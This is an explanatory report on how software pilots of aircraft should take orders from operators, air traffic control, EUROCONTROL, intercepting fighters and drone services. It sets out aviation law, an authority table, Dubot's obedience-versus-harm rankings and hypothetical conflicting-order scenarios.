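# How an AI pilot should obey authorised people: operators, air traffic services and the network manager

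## Who gives orders to an aircraft, and what an AI pilot is

An AI pilot is software that makes the decisions a human pilot would make in flight, including how to respond to orders. An order is any message telling the aircraft to do something. Most orders come from the operator or from air traffic services. The operator is the organisation responsible for the flight, such as an airline or a drone company. Air traffic services are ground services that keep aircraft apart, direct them and give them information. The best known is air traffic control. The network manager is less directly involved with individual aircraft, and balances traffic demand against capacity across a region. In Europe, the network manager is EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation.

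Human pilots follow almost every instruction from operators, air traffic services and the network manager. They can depart from an instruction when the safety of the aircraft requires it, because every flight has a pilot in command, who has final legal responsibility for its safety. An AI pilot likewise has to follow orders promptly enough that controllers can rely on it, but it must not obey an instruction to descend if doing so would make it hit another aircraft.

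### One flight, gate to gate

On an invented but ordinary airline flight from Hamburg to Barcelona, the first order arrives before the engines start. The airline has filed a flight plan giving the route, cruising level and times, and EUROCONTROL has compared it with everyone else's plans for the morning. Too many flights are due to cross the same piece of French airspace at once, so EUROCONTROL assigns this one a departure slot, which is a take-off time 25 minutes later than planned, with a window from five minutes before it to ten minutes after. EUROCONTROL sends the slot to the airline and the Hamburg tower, and they tell the crew, since EUROCONTROL doesn't speak to the aircraft itself. The tower controller enforces the slot by holding the aircraft on the ground until the window opens.

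Next, the ground controller, who manages the taxiways, issues a taxi clearance. A clearance is a controller's permission to proceed under stated conditions. A taxi clearance names a route and a point short of the runway where the aircraft must stop. The pilot repeats the message, and the controller checks it for errors. This repetition, called a readback, follows nearly every important order. A different controller in the tower then clears the flight for take-off.

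During the climb, a departure controller tells the crew to turn left onto a heading of 210 degrees. This is an instruction because it requires a particular action. The pilot either performs it or replies that the aircraft is unable to. (A single radio message often contains both clearances and instructions.) Some minutes later the flight enters the upper airspace of north-western Germany, which controllers in Maastricht handle. One of them needs the aircraft 2,000 feet lower because of crossing traffic and sends the change of level as a text message to a cockpit screen. The same controller mentions that crews ahead have reported turbulence. This report is advice, which the crew may use or ignore.

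An aircraft is flying over France when the airline's dispatcher, the employee who plans and follows the flight from the ground, asks the captain to divert to Valencia. Thunderstorms have closed Barcelona to arrivals, and the airline has engineers and a spare crew in Valencia. The captain is far freer to decline this request than a controller's instruction. If the captain agrees, the crew must still get a new clearance from air traffic control before turning, because the dispatcher knows about engineers and connecting passengers but not about the other aircraft on the way to Valencia. The controller knows about the traffic but probably not how much fuel is on board, which the crew know.

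By the time the aircraft parks, its crew has dealt with perhaps a dozen controllers and one dispatcher. The captain has had to reconcile their orders, usually without thinking of this as a separate task.

### How the orders travel

Most orders are still given by voice radio. All the aircraft in a controller's area share one frequency, so pilots hear one another's orders and sometimes catch a mistake in an order meant for another aircraft. If two people transmit at once, they block each other. Data link, which carried the change of level over Germany, sends written messages to a single aircraft, and the crew answer with standard replies. Exchanges take longer than by voice, but writing reduces the risk of mishearing.

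An aircraft with no pilot aboard usually has another channel, the command link, a radio connection through which a remote pilot controls the aircraft. The remote pilot is a person on the ground who can intervene in the flight. The link adds a step to the path of an order, and every step takes time and can fail. A controller speaks, the aircraft's radio receives the words, a ground link carries them to the remote pilot, and the remote pilot's response goes back up the command link.

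*Integrating civil unmanned aircraft operating autonomously in non-segregated airspace* (Dubot, 2012) examined what the international rules of the air would require of an aircraft with nobody aboard. It assumed, as was common among planners then, that such an aircraft should behave like a crewed one and make no special demands on controllers. The rules on communication are fairly concrete. The aircraft must comply with instructions from the appropriate air traffic unit, report its position, tell the unit about any deviation, and maintain continuous contact, if possible by both radio and data link. If contact fails, it must try every other available means of restoring it.

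An aircraft should follow its flight plan, and where it cannot, its behaviour should still be predictable. For example, it might hold its heading and speed for a while and then rejoin the route, or land at the nearest suitable aerodrome. Dubot thought this among the most challenging requirements for an aircraft that chooses between options, some of which come from controllers in mid-flight. Its designers would have to identify the alternatives beforehand. Dubot also proposed that an autonomous aircraft should obey authorised personnel unless obeying would lead to injury. The proposal included the network manager among those personnel, although today its decisions reach an aircraft only through other people.

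### Autopilot, remote pilot, AI pilot

The autopilot of the Hamburg flight was probably engaged when the instruction to turn left came. The pilot heard the instruction, judged it reasonable, and set 210 on a dial. The autopilot then banked the aircraft but had no part in the decision to turn.

Mishra and Palanisamy (2023), in *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility*, distinguish automation from autonomy, though they concede that no standard definitions exist. They describe automation, such as an autopilot, as following a largely fixed set of steps within known limits. A human has to supervise it throughout and take over when conditions leave those limits. They define autonomy as performing satisfactorily under serious uncertainty, and compensating for failures, without outside help. Their example is a delivery drone with a fixed start, a fixed destination and a planned route. Gusts push it off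 the route, and at the end it has to find a clear patch of driveway to land on.

They also put machine learning at the core of autonomy. That seems too narrow for the question of orders. Software that decides whether to accept an order to descend makes a pilot's decision, whether its makers trained it on data or wrote its rules by hand.

Remote piloting moves the pilot out of the aircraft but leaves the decisions with a person. In the regulators' terms that Dubot reported, a licensed remote pilot fully controls a remotely piloted aircraft from another place, while an autonomous unmanned aircraft allows no pilot intervention in the management of the flight. Most of the aircraft described below fall in the wide gap between these categories. Dubot's more useful working definition covers any unmanned aircraft that must, at a given moment, manage its flight and make decisions without human intervention,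 even if people on the ground can still send it orders. Under that definition, control of an aircraft can pass from a remote pilot to an AI pilot mid-flight because the command link has dropped out.

### What is flying at the end of 2026

An eVTOL is an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically, and most are meant as air taxis. According to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026), as of 1 December the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had not approved the design of any eVTOL, a step called type certification. But the federal eVTOL Integration Pilot Program lets manufacturers fly real missions before certification, and three are using it to test autonomous flight.

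One of the three is Elroy Air, whose Chaparral cargo aircraft flew in Louisiana in late August. AIN calls the aircraft autonomous, but the FAA (2026) called it remotely piloted when announcing the Louisiana demonstration. The labels are a poor guide here, and it is more informative to ask what the humans were doing.

Joby Aviation's entry is a converted Cessna Caravan, a small single-engined cargo and passenger aeroplane. In September it flew from California to North Carolina, 3,199 miles with stops. The software handled taxiing, take-offs, navigation and landings, and Joby says the safety pilot on board made no control inputs (Ryan, *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast*, 2026). Supervisors followed the flight from up to 2,323 miles away. This is an impressive demonstration of flying, but it is weaker evidence that the software can obey orders, because a person dealt with the controllers.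 Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026) explains that a remote pilot on the ground is the pilot in command, updates the flight plans and talks to air traffic control over the aircraft's standard radios.

Reliable Robotics also flies a Caravan, and in October it began demonstrations at Albuquerque International Sunport. The airport mixes military and civilian traffic in Class C airspace (Daleo, *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*, 2026), where aircraft must be in two-way radio contact with controllers. The system is designed to manage every phase from taxi to landing under a remote pilot's supervision (Ryan, *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport*, 2026), and the company plans cargo flights to Santa Fe and Durango, Colorado. For the Albuquerque flights, the remote pilot sat in Mountain View, California, and AIN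 reports that a safety pilot was on board.

Wisk Aero wants to carry passengers with no pilot aboard. Its Generation 6 air taxi, the aircraft in its application for FAA certification, has made its first flight, as Australian Flying reported in *Wisk Completes First Flight of Generation 6 Autonomous eVTOL* (2026). Testing is at an early stage, and AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026) reports that autonomous hover tests at a new landing pad are scheduled in phases to early 2028. Wisk's plan includes a human too, but has that person supervise more aircraft at once. In a simulation with NASA, one supervisor on the ground looked after three aircraft and spoke to the controllers for all of them, in routine flight and when things went wrong. The researchers measured response times, task delays and workload, among other things, according to Ryan in *Wisk, NASA Test Single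 Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (2026). These measures matter because, if two of the three aircraft receive urgent orders in the same ten seconds, one of them will have to wait for the supervisor or rely on its own software to decide.

China has gone further with passengers. An EHang executive cited in *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026) says the company's EH216-S has completed more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei. The aircraft has a type certificate, and EHang's joint venture in Hefei holds an operating certificate. Commercial service has not started, and Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* describes an "indefinite regulatory stall at home".

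Merlin, a Boston company, may have the programme most relevant to orders. Ryan reported in *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (2026) that New Zealand's regulators had finished a software-verification review of Merlin's flight-control and automated communication functions. The review is a step towards certification but well short of it. It does, however, concern dealing with the controller, a job that Joby and Wisk leave to a person.

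### A descent with traffic below

Suppose an aircraft with an AI pilot is cruising at 35,000 feet and a controller orders it down to 31,000. Its sensors show another aircraft at 33,000 feet, almost directly below and on nearly the same course. At an ordinary descent rate of 2,000 feet a minute, the two would be 1,000 feet apart after thirty seconds, which is the usual minimum at those levels. After one minute they would be at the same height.

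Obeying looks like a mistake. The controller may have overlooked the lower aircraft, or meant the order for another flight with a similar call sign. But the controller may know something the sensors cannot show. Perhaps the lower aircraft has just been told to turn away. Perhaps a third aircraft is converging at 35,000 feet and the controller wants that level empty, in which case staying there is more dangerous. The sensor return could also be false. A human pilot would most likely stay level for a moment and query the order, which would use up much of the thirty seconds.

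Equipment that could cause such a disagreement already exists. Reliable's aircraft carries a radar and the FAA's ACAS X collision avoidance software, which together resolve traffic conflicts autonomously, according to Albuquerque International Sunport's *Reliable Robotics, City of Albuquerque Aviation Department Partner to Enhance Aviation Safety* (2026). A collision avoidance system can issue a resolution advisory, a command to climb or descend, which may contradict the controller's instruction. A remote pilot watching a delayed picture from another state may want the aircraft to do something different from either.

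Before such an aircraft carries anyone, its designers have to answer these questions:

1. Who may order this aircraft to descend at this point in its flight, and who prevails if the company or the remote pilot wants something else?
2. Does avoiding harm always come before obeying, or can an order sometimes justify a small added risk?
3. How can the AI pilot tell that the voice or text came from a controller entitled to give the order?
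4. How do both ends make sure that the aircraft has understood "descend to 31,000 feet", and that the order was meant for this flight?
5. How should the AI pilot test the descent for danger, given thirty seconds and sensors that may be wrong?
6. What should it do when the controller, the remote pilot and the collision avoidance system call for different things?
7. When may it refuse, and who, if anyone, may overrule the refusal?
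8. What should it do if the radio and the command link fail halfway down?
9. How do programmers turn the answers into software that ranks one duty above another?
10. How can a regulator find out, before an accident does, whether the aircraft obeys and refuses as its designers intended?

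## Listing who may order what

Who may order the aircraft to descend, and who prevails if someone else disagrees, is probably the easiest of the ten questions to answer on paper. The answer is an authority table, which lists who may give which orders in each phase of flight and who prevails in a conflict. Aviation law already contains most of the entries, scattered across rules written for human pilots. A designer should copy them rather than try to improve on them, because controllers and fighter pilots will expect the aircraft to behave as the law requires.

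### The pilot in command

The pilot in command receives far more orders than he or she gives. The pilot still has to come first in this list, because how binding anyone else's orders are depends on how far the pilot may depart from them.

In Europe the main text is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012), which contains the Standardised European Rules of the Air (SERA). Under SERA.2010, the pilot in command must follow the rules when operating the aircraft, and may depart from them only where "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety". SERA.2015 gives the pilot in command "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft while in command". Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), has the same wording, so most countries' rules contain very similar wording.

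US rules divide authority in a similar way. The pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and is the final authority on its operation under 14 CFR 91.3(a), as quoted in Angle of Attack's *4-4-1. Clearance*, a flight school's copy of a passage from the FAA's manual for pilots. eCFR's *§ 91.123 Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* (1989), from the online edition of the federal regulations, sets out the duty to obey air traffic control (ATC). A pilot may deviate from a clearance only with an amended clearance, in an emergency, or in response to a resolution advisory. Except in an emergency, nobody may fly contrary to a controller's instruction in an area under air traffic control. A pilot who is unsure what a clearance means must ask at once, and a pilot who has deviated in an emergency must tell the controllers as soon as possible.

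These texts differ in how serious a situation must be before the pilot may depart from an order. "Absolutely necessary" sounds stricter than "emergency". The FAA's manual sets a lower threshold, which is met when the pilot thinks a clearance would put the aircraft in jeopardy, but the pilot's first step is then to ask for a different clearance. None of these provisions gives a number, such as a distance or a probability of collision. A human captain judges whether the situation is serious enough and may have to defend that judgement to the regulator afterwards. For an AI pilot, somebody has to write the threshold down before the flight.

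The pilot in command also gives orders. In the UK, article 244 of *The Air Navigation Order 2016* (2016) requires everyone in an aircraft to obey the pilot in command's lawful commands given for the safety of the aircraft and the people in it. It is doubtful whether a passenger would have to obey the same command from software, since the article assumes that the pilot in command is a person.

### Air traffic control

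Under SERA, an aircraft needs a clearance before it operates as a controlled flight. It must then keep to its current flight plan until a controller clears a change, unless an emergency requires immediate action.

Under SERA.8015, controllers may issue clearances solely to separate traffic and keep it moving, so a controller may not send a flight to Valencia just because the airline has engineers there. This limit is hard to apply in flight, because an AI pilot cannot see a controller's reasons, and even a genuine controller could misuse their authority.

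Whether an order binds also depends on where the aircraft is. European airspace is divided into classes A to G. In Class C, which includes everything above about 19,500 feet, every flight needs a clearance. In Class G, no flight needs one. Ground staff there give information and suggestions, and the European Commission's rules leave the final decision on any suggested change of plan to the pilot in command. The same person on the same frequency may therefore give an aircraft binding instructions and, a few minutes later, only information. An AI pilot has to check which class of airspace it is in before it checks who is speaking.

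The AI pilot also has to know which unit is controlling it. A unit further along the route may issue a "downstream clearance" in advance, but it must make clear to the pilot that it is one. Unless the units have coordinated, such a clearance changes the flight only within the issuing unit's airspace. The eCFR text forbids a pilot to fly a clearance that a controller has issued to another aircraft's pilot, unless air traffic control authorises it. Software that receives every message on a shared frequency needs both this rule and the one on downstream clearances.

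On the ground, some orders are given by lights or hand signals. A taxiing aircraft must hold at a lit stop bar, a row of lights across the taxiway, and may move on only when the lights are off and it has any clearance it needs. It must also obey a marshaller's hand signals. SERA requires marshallers to be trained and approved, and to wear a fluorescent vest so that crews can tell who is in charge. An AI pilot without good cameras would miss both kinds of order.

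### The operator

The operator has the most authority before take-off. It decides whether the flight takes place, where it goes and what it carries, and it writes the operations manual that the crew must follow.

The operator has much less power once the aircraft is flying. For commercial flights, *CAT.GEN.MPA.105 Responsibilities of the commander*, published by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), requires the commander (the pilot in command) to take whatever action he or she considers necessary in an emergency that requires an immediate decision. It also allows the commander in such an emergency to deviate from rules, methods and operational procedures, including the company's own, in the interest of safety. For one group of British aircraft, *Responsibilities and authority of pilot in command*, article 68 of the same Air Navigation Order, more explicitly makes the pilot in command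 responsible for starting, continuing, ending or diverting a flight in the interest of safety.

The operator cannot command the controllers either. SERA.7005 only requires air traffic services to have due regard for operators' requirements and to give operators the information they need. SERA.8020 lists what a request to the controller for a change of destination must contain, including the revised route, time estimates and alternate aerodromes. An AI pilot that receives the company message "divert to Valencia" and judges the diversion safe should send this request first, and turn the aircraft only after the controller has cleared the new route.

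A human captain can refuse the company's orders because the law gives the captain independent authority, but an operator that can edit an AI pilot's settings could raise its own rank in the table. It would be sensible to prevent the operator from editing the table, and to treat any change to it like a change to the aircraft's design.

### The network manager

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/123* (2019) governs the network manager, whose functions are designing the European route network, managing traffic flow, and coordinating radio frequencies and transponder codes. The regulation was still in force early this year, as EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, has a Commission decision of February 2026 that applies it. It covers member states, airspace users (including airlines), air navigation service providers and airport operators, among others. It gives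 the network manager no line of command to an aircraft in flight.

Even the network manager's power over airlines and controllers is partly cooperative. According to one recital (a passage that explains the purpose of an EU act but creates no duties), the network manager should work with them "in partnership" and should be able to introduce flow management measures to make the best use of capacity. Other recitals cite the shooting down of flight MH17 in 2014 and the attack at Brussels airport in 2016 as reasons for having a central body to coordinate the response to a crisis. States still keep sovereignty over their airspace.

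An operator planning an instrument flight in the single European sky must send the flight plan to the network manager, directly or through an air traffic services office. If the network manager assigns a departure slot, SERA.8015 lists it among the contents of the air traffic control clearance, so the crew are obeying a controller when they keep to it. An operator that cannot meet the usual fifteen-minute window has to obtain another slot, and EUROCONTROL also has a procedure for swapping slots between flights.

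Reroutings work similarly. Before departure, the network manager can propose a route around the congested area, and the operator adopts it by changing the flight plan. After take-off, the controller handling the aircraft issues any new route as an ordinary clearance.

If an aircraft directly receives a message that appears to come from the network manager, the AI pilot should treat it as information, pass it to the operator, and change nothing until a controller issues a clearance.

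### Drone traffic services

Drones that fly beyond their operators' sight need information about obstacles, weather and other aircraft. In *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, expects drone traffic services to provide this information digitally, probably without a human controller. It recommended new legislation so that the CAA can certify the providers, because several of the planned services do not fit the existing categories.

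The EU calls airspace with such services U-space. Drone operators there obtain authorisation for each flight from a service provider. The European Commission's rules require crewed aircraft flying in U-space without an air traffic control service to make themselves electronically visible to the providers, but this rule does not oblige them to take the providers' orders.

Authority is hard to assign in airspace where drone services and controllers both operate. The Law Commission says controlled airspace needs a single controlling authority, because aircraft would otherwise receive conflicting instructions. It made no recommendation on how to arrange this, since the CAA is still working out its long-term approach. Until the arrangement is settled, the cautious entry for the table is that air traffic control's instructions take priority over a drone traffic service's wherever a controller is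 responsible for the traffic.

### Intercepting state aircraft

A state may send a military or police aircraft to identify a civil aircraft or lead it away, for example if it has strayed or stopped answering the radio. The CAA's *SERA.11015 Interception*, the UK version of the European rule, requires the pilot in command of the intercepted aircraft to follow the interceptor's instructions immediately. The pilot must also notify air traffic services if possible, try to reach the interceptor on the emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz, and set the transponder to the emergency code 7700 unless air traffic services instruct otherwise. AirNav Ireland's *ENR 1.12 Interception Of Civil Aircraft* (2026), a current publication from an EU state, lists the same basic duties.

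If radio instructions "from any sources" conflict with the interceptor's, the pilot must request immediate clarification while continuing to comply with the interceptor. That includes instructions from the controller and the company.

This rule still allows the pilot not to comply in some cases. To signal that the aircraft cannot comply, the pilot switches all available lights on and off at regular intervals. Irregular flashing of all available lights signals distress, so lighting software with a timing fault could give the wrong signal. An interceptor can order a landing by lowering its landing gear and flying over the runway with steady landing lights, but the intercepted aircraft lands only if its pilot considers it safe.

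Many of these orders are visual. The interceptor normally flies slightly above, ahead and to the left of the aircraft, rocks its wings and flashes its navigation lights. An aircraft with nobody aboard needs cameras that cover that position and software that recognises the signals, or a remote pilot who can see them well enough. If the two crews make radio contact but share no language, the rule lists a few phrases to use, including "CAN NOT" for "unable to comply", and each side should transmit every phrase twice.

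The AI pilot's table needs a version for each country on the route because arrangements vary somewhat between countries. CAA's *GM1 SERA.11015(a) Interception* explains that states must notify ICAO if they use an alternative to the standard arrangements over their own territory. Over the high seas, ICAO's Annex 2 applies without exception.

### The completed table

The rows below run roughly from the strongest authority in flight to the weakest.

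| Who | Legal basis | What they may order | Addressee | When it binds | What prevails over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot in command | SERA.2010 and 2015; 14 CFR 91.3; Air Navigation Order, article 244 | Safety commands to people aboard; departure from other orders | Everyone aboard | Throughout the flight; departure only where safety requires it | No other person's order, when safety requires departure |
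| Intercepting state aircraft | SERA.11015; ICAO Annex 2 | Follow, land, proceed | Pilot in command | Immediately, until release | Collision avoidance; inability to comply; an unsafe landing |
| Air traffic control | SERA.8015 and 8020; 14 CFR 91.123 | Clearances and instructions to separate traffic and keep it moving | Pilot in command | In controlled airspace and on the manoeuvring area of a controlled aerodrome | Emergency; resolution advisory; interceptor |
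| Drone traffic services | EU U-space rules; UK rules still to come | Flight authorisations; traffic information | Drone operator or remote pilot | In designated airspace | Air traffic control, where it is responsible (provisional) |
| Network manager | Regulation 2019/123; SERA.8015 for slots | Departure slots; proposed reroutings | Operator and air traffic services, never the aircraft | Mostly before departure; on the crew, only through a clearance | Safety; the controller's current clearance |
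| Operator | Operations manual; limits in CAT.GEN.MPA.105 | Whether and where to fly; requests to divert | Crew, remote pilot or AI pilot | Fully before take-off; in flight, if safe and cleared | All the relevant authorities above |

The collision avoidance system has no row because it is equipment on the aircraft, not a person with authority. It still affects the ranking, since under SERA.3201 nothing in the rules relieves the pilot in command of the responsibility to take whatever action will best avert a collision, including acting on a resolution advisory.

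### Who holds the pilot's duties when there is no pilot

Most of the table depends on a pilot in command who receives the orders and may depart from them. If nobody is aboard, the law has to give that role to someone elsewhere.

The Law Commission would usually treat someone on the ground as the pilot of an automatic flight. It recommended keeping the current UK definition, under which anyone who oversees such a flight and can intervene to change its course is a remote pilot. An operation counts as autonomous only if no remote pilot can intervene. The commission notes that this makes it hard for an operation to qualify as autonomous and easy for it to qualify as remotely piloted. It concluded that the "flight supervisor" some companies want, who watches several aircraft and steps in only by exception, would also be a remote pilot.

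By that definition, Joby's Caravan was remotely piloted as it crossed the United States, no matter how little its remote pilot had to do. Wisk's supervisor would be the remote pilot of three aircraft at once. The commission recommended that, if regulators authorise one person to fly several aircraft, the regulations should state clearly that this is lawful. It would also give the remote pilot a commander's responsibilities on commercial flights. The top row of the table then still has a person's name in it, and the AI pilot acts on that person's behalf.

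An aircraft can take orders and still be autonomous. Controllers change the course of aircraft without becoming their remote pilots, because they are not responsible for operating the flight. Company staff are harder to classify. If a dispatcher can send "divert to Valencia" and the software always does so once a controller agrees, the dispatcher can change the aircraft's course in flight, which looks much like what a remote pilot does. If the software may refuse, it is less clear whether the dispatcher can intervene or only ask. A company that wants its flights to count as autonomous would probably have to give up the power to force a change, which is one of the safeguards regulators are likely to want.

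Where truly nobody can intervene, the commission would move some of the pilot's duties to the operator. Its firmest proposal concerns the "specific" category, drone operations that generally need the CAA's authorisation but not full certification. Existing rules tell the operator of an autonomous drone to allocate the remote pilot's duties to someone. The commission thought this difficult when there is no remote pilot to receive them, and recommended that the operator should instead have to use an aircraft that can perform them itself. The aircraft would have to:

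- comply with the limits and conditions of its authorisation, and with restrictions on particular areas;
- avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft, and discontinue the flight when continuing may endanger others;
- comply with the operator's procedures;
- stay away from emergency response work unless the responsible emergency services permit it to enter.

This is a significant change for designers of AI pilots, because the aircraft itself must now obey orders and avoid harm. The list also gives the emergency services a small role in the authority table. They can let a drone into an area it must otherwise avoid.

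The commission settled much less for the "certified" category, which includes passenger flights. The UK does not yet have operational requirements for autonomous flights in this category. The commission discussed giving the pilot's duties to the operator, to any cabin and ground crew, or to a new kind of flight supervisor who could not intervene in flight but would be responsible for matters such as pre-flight checks and seat belts. It leaned towards making the operator legally responsible for overall safety, but thought there was too much uncertainty for a formal recommendation.

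Deciding whether to depart from a clearance is one of the hardest duties to assign. A company can take on legal responsibility for a flight, but only the software could decide within thirty seconds whether a descent is too dangerous. The commission observed that many rules of the air depend on human judgement, pilot discretion or voice communication, and so do not work for fully autonomous flight. An AI pilot with no human supervisor would therefore have no clear legal power to disobey the people on its list, even though the list itself is clear. The commission recommended a forum of regulators, companies and other airspace users to consider changes to the rules.

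Another gap is that the UK's drone regulation does not cover switching between remotely piloted and autonomous phases during a flight. If the government permits switching, the commission recommends that the rules set out the conditions for it and state who is responsible before, during and after the change. The government has a year from publication to respond in full to this and the commission's other recommendations.

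ICAO's new operating rules also assume a remote pilot. ICAO published Part IV of Annex 6 to the Chicago Convention in July 2024, and it applies from 26 November 2026. The Law Commission describes it as setting high-level requirements for operating remotely piloted aircraft, including detecting and avoiding other traffic, communications, emergency response, the certification and training of operators, and how to establish, assure and terminate the command link. The commission expects the UK to implement these requirements. The rules should help a company like Reliable Robotics, whose software flies under a remote pilot's supervision, more than one that wants to remove the remote pilot.

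### Four orders at once

Suppose a cargo aircraft with an AI pilot is flying from Leipzig to Toulouse. It is at 24,000 feet over central France, and a remote pilot in Leipzig can intervene. Within a minute, four orders arrive:

- The company tells the aircraft to divert to Lyon, where a customer wants the freight.
- The controller instructs it to maintain its present heading and level.
- A message gives a new departure slot for its return flight that evening, 50 minutes later than the old one.
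- A fighter appears ahead and to the left, rocks its wings, flashes its navigation lights and begins a slow turn to the left.

The slot change needs no action from the aircraft. It is addressed to the operator and the tower at Toulouse, and it concerns a flight that has not started. Even if the aircraft were already parked at Toulouse, the AI pilot would wait for the tower's clearance rather than act on the message.

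The fighter comes first among the other three. The AI pilot rocks the aircraft's wings, flashes its navigation lights at irregular intervals and follows the turn. It sets the transponder to 7700, tells the controller what is happening and calls the fighter on 121.5 MHz. It watches for other traffic throughout the turn, because it must still avoid collisions while following an interceptor.

The turn conflicts with the controller's instruction, so the AI pilot asks for immediate clarification and keeps following the fighter while it waits. The interception rule also requires air traffic services to contact the military unit directing the fighter, relay messages where necessary and coordinate with that unit to keep the intercepted aircraft safe. The controller would probably withdraw the instruction and move other aircraft out of the way.

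The AI pilot tells the company that it is unable to divert to Lyon for now, and why. If the fighter then breaks away in a climbing turn of 90 degrees or more, which means "you may proceed", the AI pilot rocks the wings in acknowledgement and asks the controller for a route. It can then reconsider Lyon. If the diversion is safe, it sends the controller the revised route, times and alternate aerodromes, and turns once it has a clearance.

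The table leaves open what the remote pilot should do. Under the Law Commission's approach, the remote pilot would be the one who must follow the fighter "immediately", but can see it only through the aircraft's cameras and a radio link. The designers have to decide whether the AI pilot may begin the turn before the remote pilot has confirmed the signal. It probably should, because the rule requires an immediate response, but the remote pilot should be able to stop the turn if the software has mistaken a passing aircraft for an interceptor.

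Suppose the fighter leads the aircraft to a runway 1,500 metres long and signals it to land, but at its present weight the aircraft needs 1,900 metres to stop. The fighter still outranks everyone else who has given an order, but the AI pilot should not land. The rule provides a signal for this case, in which the aircraft flies over the runway between 300 and 600 metres above the aerodrome, with its landing gear raised and its landing lights flashing. It then circles until the fighter leads it to a longer runway or lets it go.

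## Deciding whether avoiding harm or obeying comes first

The authority table ranks the people who give the aircraft orders. It doesn't specify how dangerous an order must be before the aircraft should disobey it, and a designer first has to decide whether avoiding harm ranks above obedience. In the 2012 paper on autonomous aircraft in shared airspace, Thomas Dubot of ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, set out one ranking with avoiding harm at the top and another with obedience at the top.

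### Dubot's eight rules

Dubot started from the rules of the air, which cover safety, priority between aircraft, communication, predictability and emergencies. By one estimate Dubot cited, only 30% of the regulation for crewed aviation applies to unmanned aircraft as it stands, another 54% may apply or need revision, and 16% does not apply. Dubot therefore also used ICAO's eleven measures of how well a traffic system performs, such as capacity and cost-effectiveness, and work on robot ethics, including Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from a 1942 story.

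Under Asimov's laws, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two laws. Dubot's workshop slides match each law to an aviation duty. The aircraft must not fly so close to another that it creates a collision hazard, must follow instructions from the pilot, air traffic control and the network, and must not fly recklessly. It obeys only authorised personnel rather than any human being, as Asimov's robots do.

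The full set has eight rules:

| Rule | What the aircraft must do | What the rule yields to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not injure people, or let them come to injury without using the controls meant to prevent or lessen it | Nothing |
| 2 | Stay in continuous contact and obey authorised personnel, such as the operator, air traffic services and the network manager | Rule 1 |
| 3 | Protect itself and other human property, including other unmanned aircraft | Rules 1 and 2 |
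| 4 | Behave predictably, following its route or pre-programmed alternatives | Rules 1 to 3, if every planned option conflicts with them |
| 5 | Deal with other traffic according to airspace, right-of-way, emergency and interception rules | Rules 1 to 3 |
| 6 | Know its identity and status, and state them honestly | Not stated |
| 7 | Not significantly reduce the performance of the traffic system | Rules 1 to 3 |
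| 8 | Keep a complete record of its actions | Not stated |

Any flight could injure someone, so a strict reading of rule 1 would forbid all flying. The clause about controls suggests a milder reading, in which the aircraft complies as long as it uses the safeguards its designers provided. Dubot admits that the rule must still specify who identifies those safeguards.

Interception causes another difficulty. Dubot describes interception rules as "superior to any previous order", which matches the law, but rule 5 ranks interception procedures below obedience to the controller and the company. Dubot's list of authorised personnel ends in an ellipsis, so a designer could add the fighter's crew, but the aircraft would then have conflicting orders under rule 2 and no way to choose between them.

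In Dubot's example of this ranking, a crewed aircraft converges very quickly on an unmanned one, which escapes by cutting across the path of a second unmanned aircraft that has the right of way. The escaping aircraft breaks a traffic rule and risks its own destruction because only the crewed aircraft has people in it. Dubot also foresaw that other airspace users might exploit this by cutting in front of an unmanned aircraft to save time, knowing that it will always give way. The record kept under rule 8 would help to expose them afterwards.

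### The shorter set, with obedience first

Dubot also suggested that a shorter list might be less complex:

1. Stay in continuous contact and obey authorised personnel.
2. Do not endanger persons or property, unless this conflicts with obeying.
3. Behave predictably, unless every planned option conflicts with obeying or with avoiding danger.

Dubot made the swap because he or she thought people might accept autonomous flights more readily in the near future if any human order could override any other decision, and saw the shorter list as a first step towards the full one. The paper offers no survey or other evidence about public acceptance, and the swap is hard to reconcile with its statement that safety is "always the highest priority in aviation". Public acceptance would probably fall if an aircraft hit another one because it obeyed a controller who had mixed up two call signs.

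Neither list ranks the operator, air traffic services and the network manager among themselves, or includes a way for the aircraft to check that an order really comes from one of them. The authority table can supply the ranking, but the checking needs a separate mechanism. These gaps also arise outside aviation. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) treats conflicts between the parties served by an AI system as partly a question of governance, about whose interests take precedence. It also distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows anybody. Dubot's shorter list would produce a submissive aircraft unless "authorised" were defined strictly enough to exclude people without legitimate authority.

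### Why avoiding harm should come first

Orders can be mistaken, and the aircraft's sensors may detect something the sender cannot see. Suppose a balloon without a transponder is drifting 500 feet below the aircraft. It may not appear on the controller's screen, even though the aircraft's camera shows it clearly. Dubot's list of conflicts that the eight rules would create begins with this kind, in which an operator's order conflicts with onboard sensors that indicate a collision.

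An AI pilot that puts avoiding harm before obeying can still be accountable. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for self-driving cars, describes software that explicitly models exceptions to traffic rules. If the car makes an illegal manoeuvre to avoid an accident, the system logs which emergency exception permitted it. An AI pilot could likewise log which exception permitted it to depart from a clearance.

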